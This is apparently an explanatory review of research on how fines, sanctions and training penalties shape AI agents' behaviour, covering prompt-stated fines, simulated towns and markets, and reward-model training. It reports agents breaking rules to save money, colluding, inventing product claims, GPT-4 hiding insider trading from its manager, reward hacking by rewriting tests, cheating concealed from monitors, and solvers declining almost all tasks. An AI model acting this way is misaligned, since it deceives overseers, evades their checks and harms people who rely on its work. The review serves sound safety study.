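| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 93 | 40 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 92 | 71 | 20 | 96 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96 | 84 | 100 | 72 | 80 | 96 |
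| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 93 | 19 | 19 | 46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 100 | 32 | 0 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 86 |

Under the command wording, five models stayed at 100% compliance after reading about the small fine. Two Google models fell from 100%, Gemini 3 Flash to 34% and Gemma 4 to 48%. The other five fell by between 4 and 21 points, which could be chance. DeepSeek's drop, for example, was three orders out of 25. These figures don't support the claim in Okamoto and colleagues' introduction that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models they tested.

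With the small fine, the drops were larger under the neutral wording, where seven of the twelve models lost at least 28 points. Grok 4.1 Fast, which the fine had not affected under the command wording, dropped from 60% to 8%. This comparison is less reliable, though, because the two neutral notes differ in more than the fine. The note without a fine ends with a sentence saying that the lawyers "wanted us to be aware" of the regulation. The version with a fine omits that sentence, which may account for some of the fall.

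Under the neutral wording, ten of the twelve models complied more often with the large fine than with no fine, and Gemma 4's compliance rose from 32% to 92%. This suggests that the models responded, at least roughly, to the size and likelihood of the threat.

### When a fine becomes a price

Okamoto and colleagues explain the effect of the small fine by comparing it with a study of Israeli day-care centres. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that more parents collected their children late after the centres began fining them for it. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting, and the fine let them treat the extra time as something they could buy. On this account, a prompt that mentions a small fine turns Penny's legal duty into one more cost to compare with the others.

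The results with the permissive wording fit this explanation. When the note described compliance as optional and set no fine, GPT-OSS never chose a certified supplier. It chose one in 74% of trials with the small fine and in all trials with the medium fine. The note imposed no duty that a fine could weaken, so a fine could only add a reason to comply.

But the prompt with the small fine also said that an audit was unlikely. A model might have inferred that nobody cared much about the rule, rather than treating the fine as a price. Every version of the prompt that gave the amount of the fine also gave the likelihood of an audit, so the experiment can't separate these two explanations. The researchers also tested other names for the penalty. With the medium fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied in 64% of trials when the prompt called the penalty a "fine" and 28% when it used "charge", as the price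 explanation would predict. However, it complied in 60% of trials when the word was "surcharge", which sounds just as commercial.

Parents kept arriving late after the day-care centres abolished the fine. Gemini 3 Flash, however, has no memory of an earlier prompt, so a deployer who deletes the sentence about the fine should get the original behaviour back.

The models that broke the rule probably did not compare the costs carefully. In some trials, Okamoto and colleagues added a board policy that made saving money the company's top priority. The policy favoured the cheapest option despite a possible fine if the expected fine was smaller than the extra cost of complying. The large fine had an expected cost of $5,760, and non-compliance saved $2,400, so the policy did not justify breaking the rule. Even so, Kimi, DeepSeek, Grok, Gemini and Gemma complied in at most 4% of those trials. They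 seem to have followed the emphasis on saving money and ignored the condition about fines.

News of somebody else's punishment greatly increased compliance. The researchers took the neutral wording with the small fine and added that the company's Austin office had just paid "the full $4,800 fine" for a similar order. Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. This looks like general deterrence, since the bot itself had not been punished. However, the added remark also raised the expected fine, because it doubled the amount and showed that audits happen.

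With the same wording and fine, every model fell to 9% or less when the order was urgent. The researchers call urgency a universal vulnerability, but the employee's message names both certified suppliers and rules them out as too slow, so a model that went along with it was arguably obeying an instruction.

None of these fines would have fallen on Penny, so the experiment measures how a model weighs its employer's legal risk against the savings. Most agents that companies use today are in the same position. For models like Gemini 3 Flash, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amount of the fine out of the prompt. They also advise companies to write rules as commands where a model is sensitive to wording. Both suggestions follow from the figures, but only for the models tested. Ten of the twelve are open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, and none of the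 twelve is among the leading companies' strongest systems.

A company that relies on audits also needs to know whether a model will admit to breaking a rule. Penny usually did. In 96% of 6,743 violations, its answer mentioned the regulation or the penalty before recommending an uncertified supplier. GPT-4 was less open in a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, in which it acted as a stock trader under pressure from its manager. It traded on inside information and hid its reasons when it reported back. Strongly worded prohibitions in the prompt made the deception less common but did not end it. The models may have behaved differently because GPT-4 was reporting to a manager who disapproved of insider trading, while Penny was advising a colleague who wanted a cheap supplier.

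### The agent that took 54 sanctions

Penny's fines were only words, but a simulation can also enforce penalties. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of ten agents, all running on one of xAI's Grok models. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. Crimes earned an agent "Influence", which determined its wages. If another agent reported a crime and the report was proven, the offender lost Influence at once.

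In the fullest test of these sanctions, agents could report a crime from anywhere in town. Five of the ten runs relied on witnesses, and 42% of reports were proved. The other five used a signed record of every action, and 92% were proved. Across all ten runs, one agent, called Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders committed another crime after all but eight sanctions, and seven of those eight came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time left to reoffend.

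Anchor had an unusual reason to carry on. Its profile contained an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. Losing Influence can't do much to deter an agent that wants conflict, especially if being reported is part of what it wants.

Intimidation also gained agents more Influence than they could expect to lose. The researchers estimated that an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 Influence and a proven report took away 210. Victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes, so even with certain proof the expected sanction was 0.33 × 210, or about 69. With witnesses it was about 34. An agent that cared only about Influence should have kept intimidating people in both versions. Even with certain proof, agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes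 for the sanction to outweigh the gain.

The other nine agents are more informative about deterrence. In an earlier test, where agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, the researchers also ran the town without sanctions. Anchor committed 152 crimes in the unpoliced town and about 250 in each policed version. The other nine committed 39 crimes without sanctions, 18 when proof depended on witnesses, and 9 when it came from the signed record. Since agents reported only about a tenth of crimes in the policed towns, few of the nine can have learnt from being punished. They may have been responding to their prompts, which described how enforcement worked and, in the signed-record version, included the line "a reported crime is always proven".

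That would be deterrence by a stated penalty, but the evidence for it is thin. Each version had five runs, and the number of crimes varied widely between them. With the signed record, one run had 2 crimes and another had 123. The researchers therefore did no significance tests. A different simulation also suggests deterrence. In *Law in Silico* (2025), which Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite, agents committed fewer crimes in one-off decisions when they perceived the punishment as more severe.

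Reporting a crime was also dangerous. In the test with reports from anywhere, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not change the behaviour of sanctioned agents, "unlike the deterrence effect seen in human societies". That claim is too broad. The count of 54 sanctions is not in doubt, but it is mainly evidence about Anchor, an agent instructed to cause trouble, and many people also reoffend after punishment. The researchers used only Grok, which they chose because it had produced the most violent society in an earlier simulation. They also have a stake in the result, because a product that blocks crimes is needed more if sanctions fail. Two of them designed CoordX, the protocol behind the signed record, and all three designed its system of rules, which can block a crime before it happens. However, they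 registered their hypotheses in advance, published every run and reported the hypotheses that failed.

### Punishment that the players may not have expected

Economists have a standard experiment for testing whether punishment makes people cooperate. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor loses 0.6. In one version, players can then spend a token to make another player lose three. With human players, this raises contributions in the final round from about 3 tokens to about 15.

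Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the same game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. At every size, final-round contributions were slightly lower with punishment than without it, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The name of the penalty made no consistent difference. Of the four models tested with different names, the largest contributed least when the prompt called the penalty a "fee", and the second-largest contributed least when it was called "points". This is another reason to doubt that commercial words alone turn a sanction into a price.

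However, the game was a poor test of deterrence. The prompts that asked for contributions, as Teo prints them, explain the pot but never mention punishment, and an agent can't take into account a penalty it doesn't know about. The punishment was also badly aimed. At three of the six model sizes, players who gave more tended to be punished more, and at two of those three this was already true in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Punishing generous players gives them no reason to stay generous. Only the largest model clearly tended to punish those who gave least. Qwen 2.5 is also an old family, and the largest version tested is small by current standards, so newer models might behave differently.

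### Fines that broke up a cartel

Some sanctions improve outcomes in simulations. They may deter an agent, so that it chooses differently, or they may remove its gains or options, which can work even if the agent doesn't factor the penalty into its choices.

The strongest evidence that agents choose differently comes from a simulated market. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models ran two competing firms that made the same two products. Each round, both firms decided how much of each product to make, and higher total output lowered prices. The firms could not talk to each other, but they could still collude by specialising in different products, which gave each a near-monopoly. The researchers compared each firm's specialisation and each product's market shares with the levels expected under ordinary competition, then graded collusion from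 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

The experiment covered 90 markets under each of three arrangements, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching and mixed pairs. With no rules, 50% of markets reached severe collusion. In the second arrangement, the prompt prohibited collusion and market division and warned that decisions "may be monitored", but the rate of severe collusion fell only to 44.4%. Pairs of Grok-4 Fast colluded less under the ban, while pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more.

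In the third arrangement, a program monitored the market and punished firms whose behaviour looked like collusion. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profits, with a minimum of $200. A firm that persisted could be temporarily suspended. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of markets, and the average grade fell from 3.1 to 1.8.

Bojja and E (2026), in *Learning to Behave*, placed two Gemini 2.5 agents in a different simulated market and also found that rules without enforcement, which they call "cheap talk", did little. Adding a chance of enforcement improved behaviour, though the paper's wording suggests the effect was modest.

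Most of the improvement must have come from firms making different choices. The researchers measured collusion by what the firms produced, which a fine doesn't directly change. Suspension forces a firm's output to zero, but it happened only 12 times in 90 markets.

It is less clear that the firms anticipated the fines. Their prompts mentioned possible penalties from the start, yet 81 of the 90 markets still drew at least one warning, fine or other enforcement action. In those markets, the first action came around round five. The program issued 427 fines in all. The firms appear to have responded more to penalties they had already received than to the threat of penalties. They could do so because each prompt included recent market history and the firm's own notes from earlier rounds.

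The notices contained threats, but they also gave firms under review or paying fines advice to diversify across products and a count of their progress back to good standing. This guidance may explain part of the result. Instructions alone can't explain all of it, since the plain ban also included an instruction not to specialise. But no firm received only the personal notices or only the fines, so their effects can't be separated. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* proposes tests that would separate the effect of a sanction from that of the arrangements that make it understandable, proportionate and reversible.

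The firms may also have learnt to satisfy the monitor. The monitor checked for specialisation and market concentration, and the researchers used the same two measures to grade collusion, so a pair of firms that found another way to keep prices high could have scored well on both. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds.

### Giving back the fish

The clearest example of a sanction that works by removing gains comes from *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning about agents that fish from a shared stock. The agents often cooperated when left to themselves. When the researchers added one greedy outsider, cooperation collapsed and the stock fell to zero within two or three rounds, despite social pressure from the other agents.

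The researchers then let the agents vote to sanction one another. If a majority agreed, the sanctioned agent's catch was immediately returned to the water. Results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. The outsider did not have to fear or understand the vote for the others to benefit, because they got the fish back either way. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch after a delay worked less well. This would be expected if the benefit came mainly from the returned fish, since expulsion does not restore a stock that the outsider has already depleted.

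Two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone, so some agents can influence a troublemaker without formal power. But the vote was effective because it didn't depend on persuading anyone.

### Sellers who lose their stars

Online marketplaces already punish dishonest sellers by lowering their ratings. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models that wrote competing product listings. The models often invented features that the product's record did not support, such as being waterproof. Telling them to be honest made little difference. When they were under pressure to win sales, between 63% and 80% of the claims they added were still false.

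The only wording that helped much was a warning that described the loss of reputation, and it worked on just two of the models. Under the strongest pressure to win, invented claims fell to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 81% for Gemma 3 and 72% for Llama 3.3.

The researchers then made the penalty real within the simulation. The marketplace could not check the products, so it had to rely on complaints, and some buyers complain by mistake. After each round a seller lost reputation according to the formula

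P = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the seller's complaint rate and τ is a threshold slightly above the rate that an honest seller would receive. The seller's current reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1. The constant c sets the overall severity, and λ makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, whose buyers are less likely to notice a false claim.

With the researchers' values (τ = 0.075, λ = 3.6), a seller loses nothing if 7% of buyers complain. If 17.5% complain, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c, while one with no reputation left loses 0.1c. The threshold makes the penalty fairer to honest sellers, who kept all their sales under this formula but only 91% under a strong flat penalty that also counted mistaken complaints.

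A lower rating brought a seller fewer customers, which protected buyers even if the seller went on lying. As in the fishery, the sanction worked partly by limiting what the offender could do. The penalty alone did not deter sellers. When Yang and colleagues used a neutral note that mentioned neither reputation nor honesty, sellers invented about as many features with the penalty as without it.

A different note, sent only after a seller's rating had fallen, did change the sellers' behaviour. It reminded them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them, but it did not mention honesty. With this note and a memory of it, the share of invented claims fell by between 17 and 62 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that the sellers had become honest out of self-interest, because they stopped lying only when it reduced their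 sales.

Another of their findings weakens that conclusion. When the note appeared in every round, sellers also became more honest in the version where lying carried no penalty, so the reminder could evidently work without one. The penalty may have mattered mainly because it determined when the reminder appeared. It also seems unlikely that the sellers were anticipating the penalty, since about half of their claims were still false when a hint in every round explained how invented claims would cost them sales.

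The improvement lasted only while the reminder was in the prompt. Sellers without the memory feature went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered, and stopped again when their ratings fell.

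## What does a penalty during training teach a model?

A training penalty changes the model's weights, which a warning in a prompt does not, so its effect carries into every later conversation, even those where nobody mentions a rule or a fine.

Developers impose training penalties through reinforcement learning, the method of scoring answers and adjusting weights that OpenAI used for GPT-4o. The model answers a prompt several times, and a person, a program or a reward model scores each answer. Answers like the ones with above-average scores then become more likely, and answers like the others less likely. A training run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times with different prompts. The basic rule, called the policy gradient, fits on one line:

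change in weights = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

R is the score of answer y to prompt x, and b is the average score that the software compares it with. π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. The small number α keeps each step short. The software moves the weights to make an answer more likely, in proportion to how far its score is above the average. If the answer scored below average, R − b is negative and the weights move the opposite way.

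Suppose a chatbot gives four answers to a question about refunds. Two are right and score 1, one is vague and scores 0, and one invents a policy and scores −1. The average is 0.25, so the right answers become more likely and the invented policy becomes much less likely. The vague answer also becomes less likely because its score is below average, even though 0 was not meant as a penalty. If all four answers had invented a policy and scored −1, the average would also have been −1 and the weights would not have changed, so a penalty teaches the model something only if the model sometimes gives a better answer.

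### Selection rather than fear

This rule applies whether or not the model expected the penalty or would have preferred to avoid it. Training makes answers similar to one the model has already given rarer in future, whereas deterrence influences an actor who is still deciding what to do. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "incentivized" in this limited sense, to mean that training on a reward makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

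Hochberg (2026), an evolutionary biologist, argues in *Fixed or just hidden?* that penalising a model during training resembles natural selection. A model's behaviours vary and earn different rewards, and the better-rewarded ones persist. But he notes that mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas training pushes the weights in whatever direction raises the reward, so training can create a behaviour as well as preserve one. All of a model's behaviours also depend on the same weights, so penalising one can change others.

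The comparison is useful because selection keeps whatever scores well, including unwanted behaviour that the scoring fails to detect.

### What the reward model pays for

People are too slow to score every answer in a long training run, so developers often train a reward model to imitate human preferences. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the reward model has blind spots. They trained a small Qwen model and a small Llama model, each against two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. They used the average of two larger reward models as their measure of true quality. Each of the smaller reward models agreed with that average about which answer was better in about 80% of pairs.

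By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the rise in a model's score had no matching rise in quality. The paper's title refers to "rent", the economic term for income that someone collects without producing anything of equal value.

Neither of the smaller reward models could check facts. The Qwen-based one gave high scores to confident details, and the Llama-based one gave high scores to displays of diligence, such as an explanation of how to look something up. To see how these preferences had affected the trained models, Wang and colleagues asked each model 300 ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about 300 things that do not exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". The table gives percentages, averaged over three training runs for each trained model.

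| Model | Trained against | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Ordinary questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before this training | 41 | 10 | 83 |
| Qwen | Qwen-based reward model | 35 | 10 | 97 |
| Qwen | Llama-based reward model | 21 | 67 | 17 |
| Llama | Before this training | 35 | 21 | 95 |
| Llama | Qwen-based reward model | 30 | 10 | 100 |
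| Llama | Llama-based reward model | 2 | 98 | 30 |

Models trained with the Llama-based reward model mostly stopped answering, even when a correct answer existed, so a developer who measured only invented details would wrongly think the problem was fixed. The two reward models were equally accurate on the usual test, so developers could not have used it to predict that they would produce opposite faults.

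Another fault was that the models often adopted a wrong answer that the user had suggested. Neither reward model scored such answers very differently from others, and after training the models adopted them about as often as before. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fault persists if the reward model does not penalise it and grows if the reward model rewards it.

That explanation doesn't fit all the results. Before training, the Llama-based reward model also scored the Llama model's invented answers above honest admissions of uncertainty, by up to 0.56 standard deviations. Yet training the model against this reward model cut its invented answers from 95% to 30%. Deflecting the question presumably scored even higher.

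### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

A developer that can't afford a perfect scorer might still afford to check some answers properly. Wang and colleagues tested this with one pairing, the Qwen model and the Qwen-based reward model. For each answer there was a probability p that the software would check it against the better measure of quality. An unchecked answer kept the reward model's score, P. A checked answer received

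R = Q − F × max(0, (P − Q) − τ)

where Q is the answer's true quality, F sets the severity of the fine, and τ is a tolerance. The researchers set τ so that only a tenth of the original model's answers were overrated by more than that.

Suppose the reward model scores an answer at 2, its true quality is 0.5, and the tolerance is 1. The reward model has overrated the answer by 1.5, which is 0.5 above the tolerance. If the answer is checked, it scores 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 with F = 5, and 0.5 − 25 = −24.5 with F = 50. If the software checks 20% of answers when F = 5 and 2% when F = 50, the average fine is 0.5 in both cases.

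Under Becker's theory of crime, two schemes with the same expected fine should deter equally. Wang and colleagues tested whether this holds in training by having AI judges compare each trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Share of answers checked | Severity of fine (F) | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
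| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% | No fine | 68.0% |
| 100% | No fine | 75.7% |

Frequent audits with small fines work better than rare audits with large ones. Criminologists have similarly found that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. But Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect in models to the arithmetic of training, not to any perception of risk. Each weight update used 512 answers. If a tenth of them exceeded the tolerance, checking 2% would produce about one fine per update, and checking 20% would produce about ten. A single very large fine outweighs everything else in its update, so the weights change mainly in response to one answer that happened to be checked.

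Most of the improvement came from raising the checking rate from 2% to 5%, so the result is better evidence against very rare, very large fines than for checking as often as possible. Checking also replaced the reward model's score with the true one. The runs with 5% checks and no fine suggest that this replacement accounts for about a third of the gain at that rate. Wang and colleagues did not run this comparison at 20%, where the replaced scores would matter more.

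These models also have only 1 to 2 billion weights, far fewer than commercial systems. Each rate of partial checking had only three runs. Larger models may respond differently to a rare penalty, particularly if training uses bigger batches of answers, which dilute it.

Per check, random checks helped about as much as checks aimed at suspicious answers. Random checking also covered a fixed share of answers, while the targeted rule ended up checking 8.2% instead of the planned 5%. Random checks give training no selection rule to adapt to, and there was weak, inconclusive evidence that training had begun to adapt to the targeted rule.

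Long answers often score well without being better, so Wang and colleagues tried penalising length, which is only a symptom of the flawed scoring. Answers shrank to 152 tokens on average, and the trained model won only 60.4% of its comparisons, a lower share than with no correction.

### Rewarding the auditor as well

The audits in those experiments always took place at the chosen rate. If the auditor is itself a model in training, it may stop checking. Agarwal and colleagues studied this with a solver, which writes a program or declines to, and an auditor, which either tries to expose a bug or lets the program pass. Training rewards the auditor for catching a bug and penalises it for a false alarm, and each check has a cost. Checking is worthwhile for the auditor only while

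C − K > s × (C + A)

where C is the reward for a catch, K is the cost of checking, A is the penalty for a false alarm, and s is the share of the solver's programs that are right. With C = 1, A = 1 and K = 0.1, the auditor gains from checking only while s is below 0.45. A heavier penalty on the solver can raise s above that level. Training then makes checking rarer, and once checking is rare the penalty has little effect on the solver.

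Agarwal and colleagues show that under these assumptions no fixed set of rewards keeps the solver careful and the auditor idle. They therefore let the rewards change during training. After each of 80 rounds, an algorithm tested the pair on fresh problems and chose the next set of rewards from eight options. Some options were stricter on the solver, and others rewarded the auditor more for catching errors. The algorithm scored outcomes on a scale separate from these rewards: 1 for a correct program that passed unchallenged, 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an undetected wrong program.

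Wrong programs fell from 61.9% of the solver's outputs to 28.6%. The share stayed at about 60% with two fixed sets of rewards and in a version that trained only the solver. With one of the fixed sets, the auditor stopped checking as the solver improved, as the inequality predicts, and partway through training it was letting 99.7% of programs pass.

Part of the gain came from declining to answer more often. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, the solver trained with changing rewards produced fewer wrong programs than one trained with fixed right-or-wrong rewards, 57% against 84%, but it also solved fewer problems. It declined sensibly, failing 99% of the declined problems when the researchers forced it to answer them. The researchers trained the 7-billion-weight model only once with each method, so some of the difference could be luck. Programming suits this scheme unusually well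 because a test can show whether a program works, whereas developers have no comparable test for most advice about grief, law or medicine.

### Cheating that the monitor misses

A real monitor misses some misconduct, and models trained against a monitor can learn to conceal their misconduct from it. Hochberg's paper asks when a penalty should be expected to have this effect. His example is a coding agent that sometimes cheats by rewriting the tests its program has to pass. He compares three remedies:

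- **Penalise detected cheating.** The agent earns nothing whenever the monitor catches it.
- **Remove the reward for cheating.** The developer repairs the flaw, for example by making the test files read-only and scoring programs on tests the agent never sees.
- **Penalise detected cheating and reward honest reports.** The agent also earns something for saying correctly that a task can't be solved.

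Suppose the task is impossible, and appearing to complete it would bring a reward of 1. The monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating. The average rewards below ignore the effort involved and assume a reward of 0.9 for an honest report under the third remedy.

| What the agent does | No remedy | Penalty only | No reward for cheating | Penalty and reward for reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
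| Cheats openly | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cheats and conceals it | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gives up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports that the task is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

In Hochberg's mathematical model, an action becomes more common as long as it earns more than the agent's average reward. Suppose that when the penalty begins, the agent cheats openly on 60% of impossible tasks, conceals its cheating on 10% and gives up on 30%. Its average reward is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.14. Open cheating earns only 0.1 and declines, while concealed cheating earns 0.8 and spreads until it has replaced everything else. The monitor flags 56% of these tasks at the start and only 20% at the end. The developer sees a large improvement, although cheating has risen from 70% of impossible tasks to all of them.

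The penalty does work on tasks that the agent expects to solve. If honest work itself doesn't reduce the reward, an agent that is 90% sure of solving a task gets an average reward of 0.9 by trying, compared with 0.8 for concealed cheating. Below 80% confidence, concealed cheating has the higher average reward. A penalty can therefore stop an agent from cheating on easy tasks while it continues to cheat on hard ones.

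Increasing the fine has limited benefits. In this example, an agent caught cheating would have to lose the reward and pay a fine of more than four times the reward before concealed cheating earned less than giving up. If the monitor also wrongly accused honest agents 5% of the time, the fine would have to exceed 5.3 times the reward. No fine would be enough if the monitor accused honest agents as often as it caught concealed cheats. The developer doesn't know how much cheating the monitor misses, so it can't calculate the right fine from the monitor's reports. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that large, rarely imposed fines make training erratic.

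Removing the reward avoids the problem, because the model then gains nothing by hiding the cheating. But developers can fix only the flaws they know about, so if their monitors miss some, repairs too can leave undetected kinds of cheating in place. Hochberg still ranks this remedy first, together with searching for flaws before anyone reports them.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits Hochberg's emphasis on impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their shared message board. Hochberg doesn't claim that training against a monitor caused the incident, and the evidence doesn't show that it did.

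An experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, supports the link with difficulty more directly. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on programming problems that it could pass by cheating. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on an easier set. Light, infrequent penalties from a monitor didn't stop the cheating. Heavier ones suppressed it more often, but also made the model more likely to learn to satisfy the monitor instead of solving the problems. Wong and colleagues recommend easier problems, more capable monitors, and setting a monitor to catch more cheating even if it also raises more false alarms.

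### Paying for honest reports

In the worked example, a report that a task is impossible must earn a reward above 0.8 to displace concealed cheating. That is nearly as much as a solution earns, so the agent may start to report tasks it could have solved. Suppose honest work on a solvable task earns a net reward of 0.85 and a report earns 0.9. A false report is then the better choice unless the developer checks some reports and gives no reward for false ones. Checking 6% at random is just enough, because a false report then earns 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.846 on average.

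Too much checking can make concealed cheating the highest-scoring option again. If the developer checks 20% of reports and the agent thinks a task has a 10% chance of being impossible, honest work earns 0.765 on average and a report earns 0.738, while concealed cheating earns 0.8. The best rate of checking depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating, which the developer doesn't know.

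The timing of the penalty and the reward for reports mattered a great deal in Hochberg's simulations of a small neural network. When he introduced them together, concealed cheating still prevailed on impossible tasks in 50 of 100 runs. When the reward came first, 98 of 100 runs ended with honest reports. His explanation is that most tasks are solvable, and training on those discourages reports in general, so reports can become too rare for training to bring them back. These networks are tiny and choose among four fixed actions, so the exact proportions are a poor guide to how a language model would behave, but a developer could easily test the order of the two steps.

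Rewarding a model for declining to answer can also make it decline too often. Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor, rewarding it with 1 for a correct program and 0.1 for declining. It learned to decline 97.5% of the time. Wrong programs fell to 1% of its outputs, the lowest share of any model they trained, but correct programs fell to 1.5%.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced an early proof of concept for rewarding honesty after the task instead of during it. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, in a quarter of GPT-5's training the model did its task and then reported whether it had followed the rules. A separate judge scored this confession for honesty alone. Confessing to cheating did not reduce the reward for the task, so the model lost nothing by telling the truth. The waivers for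 pilots who report their own mistakes follow the same reasoning.

A model could deceive the second judge too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn that judge's reward. On a hard programming problem, a model might have a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance by cheating, so training favours cheating. But a model that has cheated can easily show how, and a judge can check one specific admission more easily than search a whole answer for faults. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time and false denials half the time, training favours confessing.

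One test used a deliberately weak judge and a task that required sentences of set lengths. During training, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the rules, because the model had learned to mislead it. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In later tests on other misconduct, models that had misbehaved were more likely after training to admit that they had failed a specific requirement. Results varied, and the confessions seemed to get worse in a test for deliberate underperformance.

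Confessions don't make misconduct rarer, because the model keeps the reward for its bad answer. Barak and colleagues present them as a way to report misconduct, not to prevent it. Models also confess less reliably when they were confused than when they broke a rule on purpose, and they may not mention a fault that nobody thought to ask about. If a developer began using confessions to punish the original answer, that would remove the model's reason to confess honestly.

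OpenAI similarly avoids using its misalignment monitors to penalise models during training. Hochberg, citing OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), reports that flagged outputs keep their rewards and stay in the training data, to avoid selecting for concealed misconduct. As a result, training continues to reward some outputs that the company knows to be bad. OpenAI's graders, which score the model's work on each task, are meant to reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

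### Removed or hidden?

Penalising misconduct during training can teach a model to hide it, but doesn't always do so. Hochberg reviews nine published experiments in which researchers trained or selected a system against misconduct that they could detect. In all nine, the misconduct became hidden or moved elsewhere under at least some conditions. But the conditions made a large difference. In one experiment, language models trained against a less accurate lie detector deceived in over 85% of their responses, while those trained against a more accurate one answered honestly. In another, using a classifier to penalise blatant, easily detected cheating prevented both the cheating and its spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. The experiments are consistent with Hochberg's theory but don't test it, because none of them measured the detection rates and costs in his formulas.

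His own analysis of published data gives some support to penalties. It covers 266 training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which models earned a reward for passing one visible programming test while other tests stayed hidden. A model that passed the visible test far more often than it passed all the tests had probably learned to satisfy that test without solving the problem, though not necessarily on purpose. Gaps of more than 30 percentage points appeared in 72% of the runs without a penalty from a deception detector. With increasingly heavy penalties, the figure fell to 53%, 34% and 14%. Models trained with heavier penalties behaved better on tests they had never seen, which would not happen if the penalties had merely hidden the fault.

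However, the detector's own scores were unreliable. In 119 of the 266 runs, they were low enough to suggest no problem, but 75 of those runs had gaps of more than 10 points. Hochberg then applied the same detector in a second way, using a frozen copy of the original model to read the answers. Of the 67 runs that passed both checks, 33 still had gaps of more than 10 points.

To tell whether a penalty has removed a behaviour or hidden it, Hochberg proposes comparing how often cheating is flagged by the training monitor and by a second monitor that the developer has never used for training or for choosing between versions. Suppose neither monitor makes false accusations, and an agent still cheats in a concealed way on 30% of tasks. If the training monitor detects 20% of this cheating, it will flag 6% of tasks, and if the second detects 60%, it will flag 18%. If the cheating has stopped, both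 will flag none. Under these assumptions, an audit of about 50 tasks would usually reveal the difference.

Agreement between the two monitors is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may share a blind spot. Wong and colleagues found that this can easily happen. When they trained a model against one AI judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which played no part in the training, fell by between 30% and 34% on the same outputs. An independent monitor should therefore rely on a different kind of evidence, such as whether a program passes tests that nobody used in training.

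The timing of a test also matters. Concealed cheating is usually rare at first, so a penalty can look successful for a long while, and a test soon after it takes effect could find honest conduct that doesn't last. In Hochberg's network simulations, concealed cheating took over after a median of 250 updates when it began at about 1% of the agent's behaviour, and after 18,450 when it began at 0.1%.

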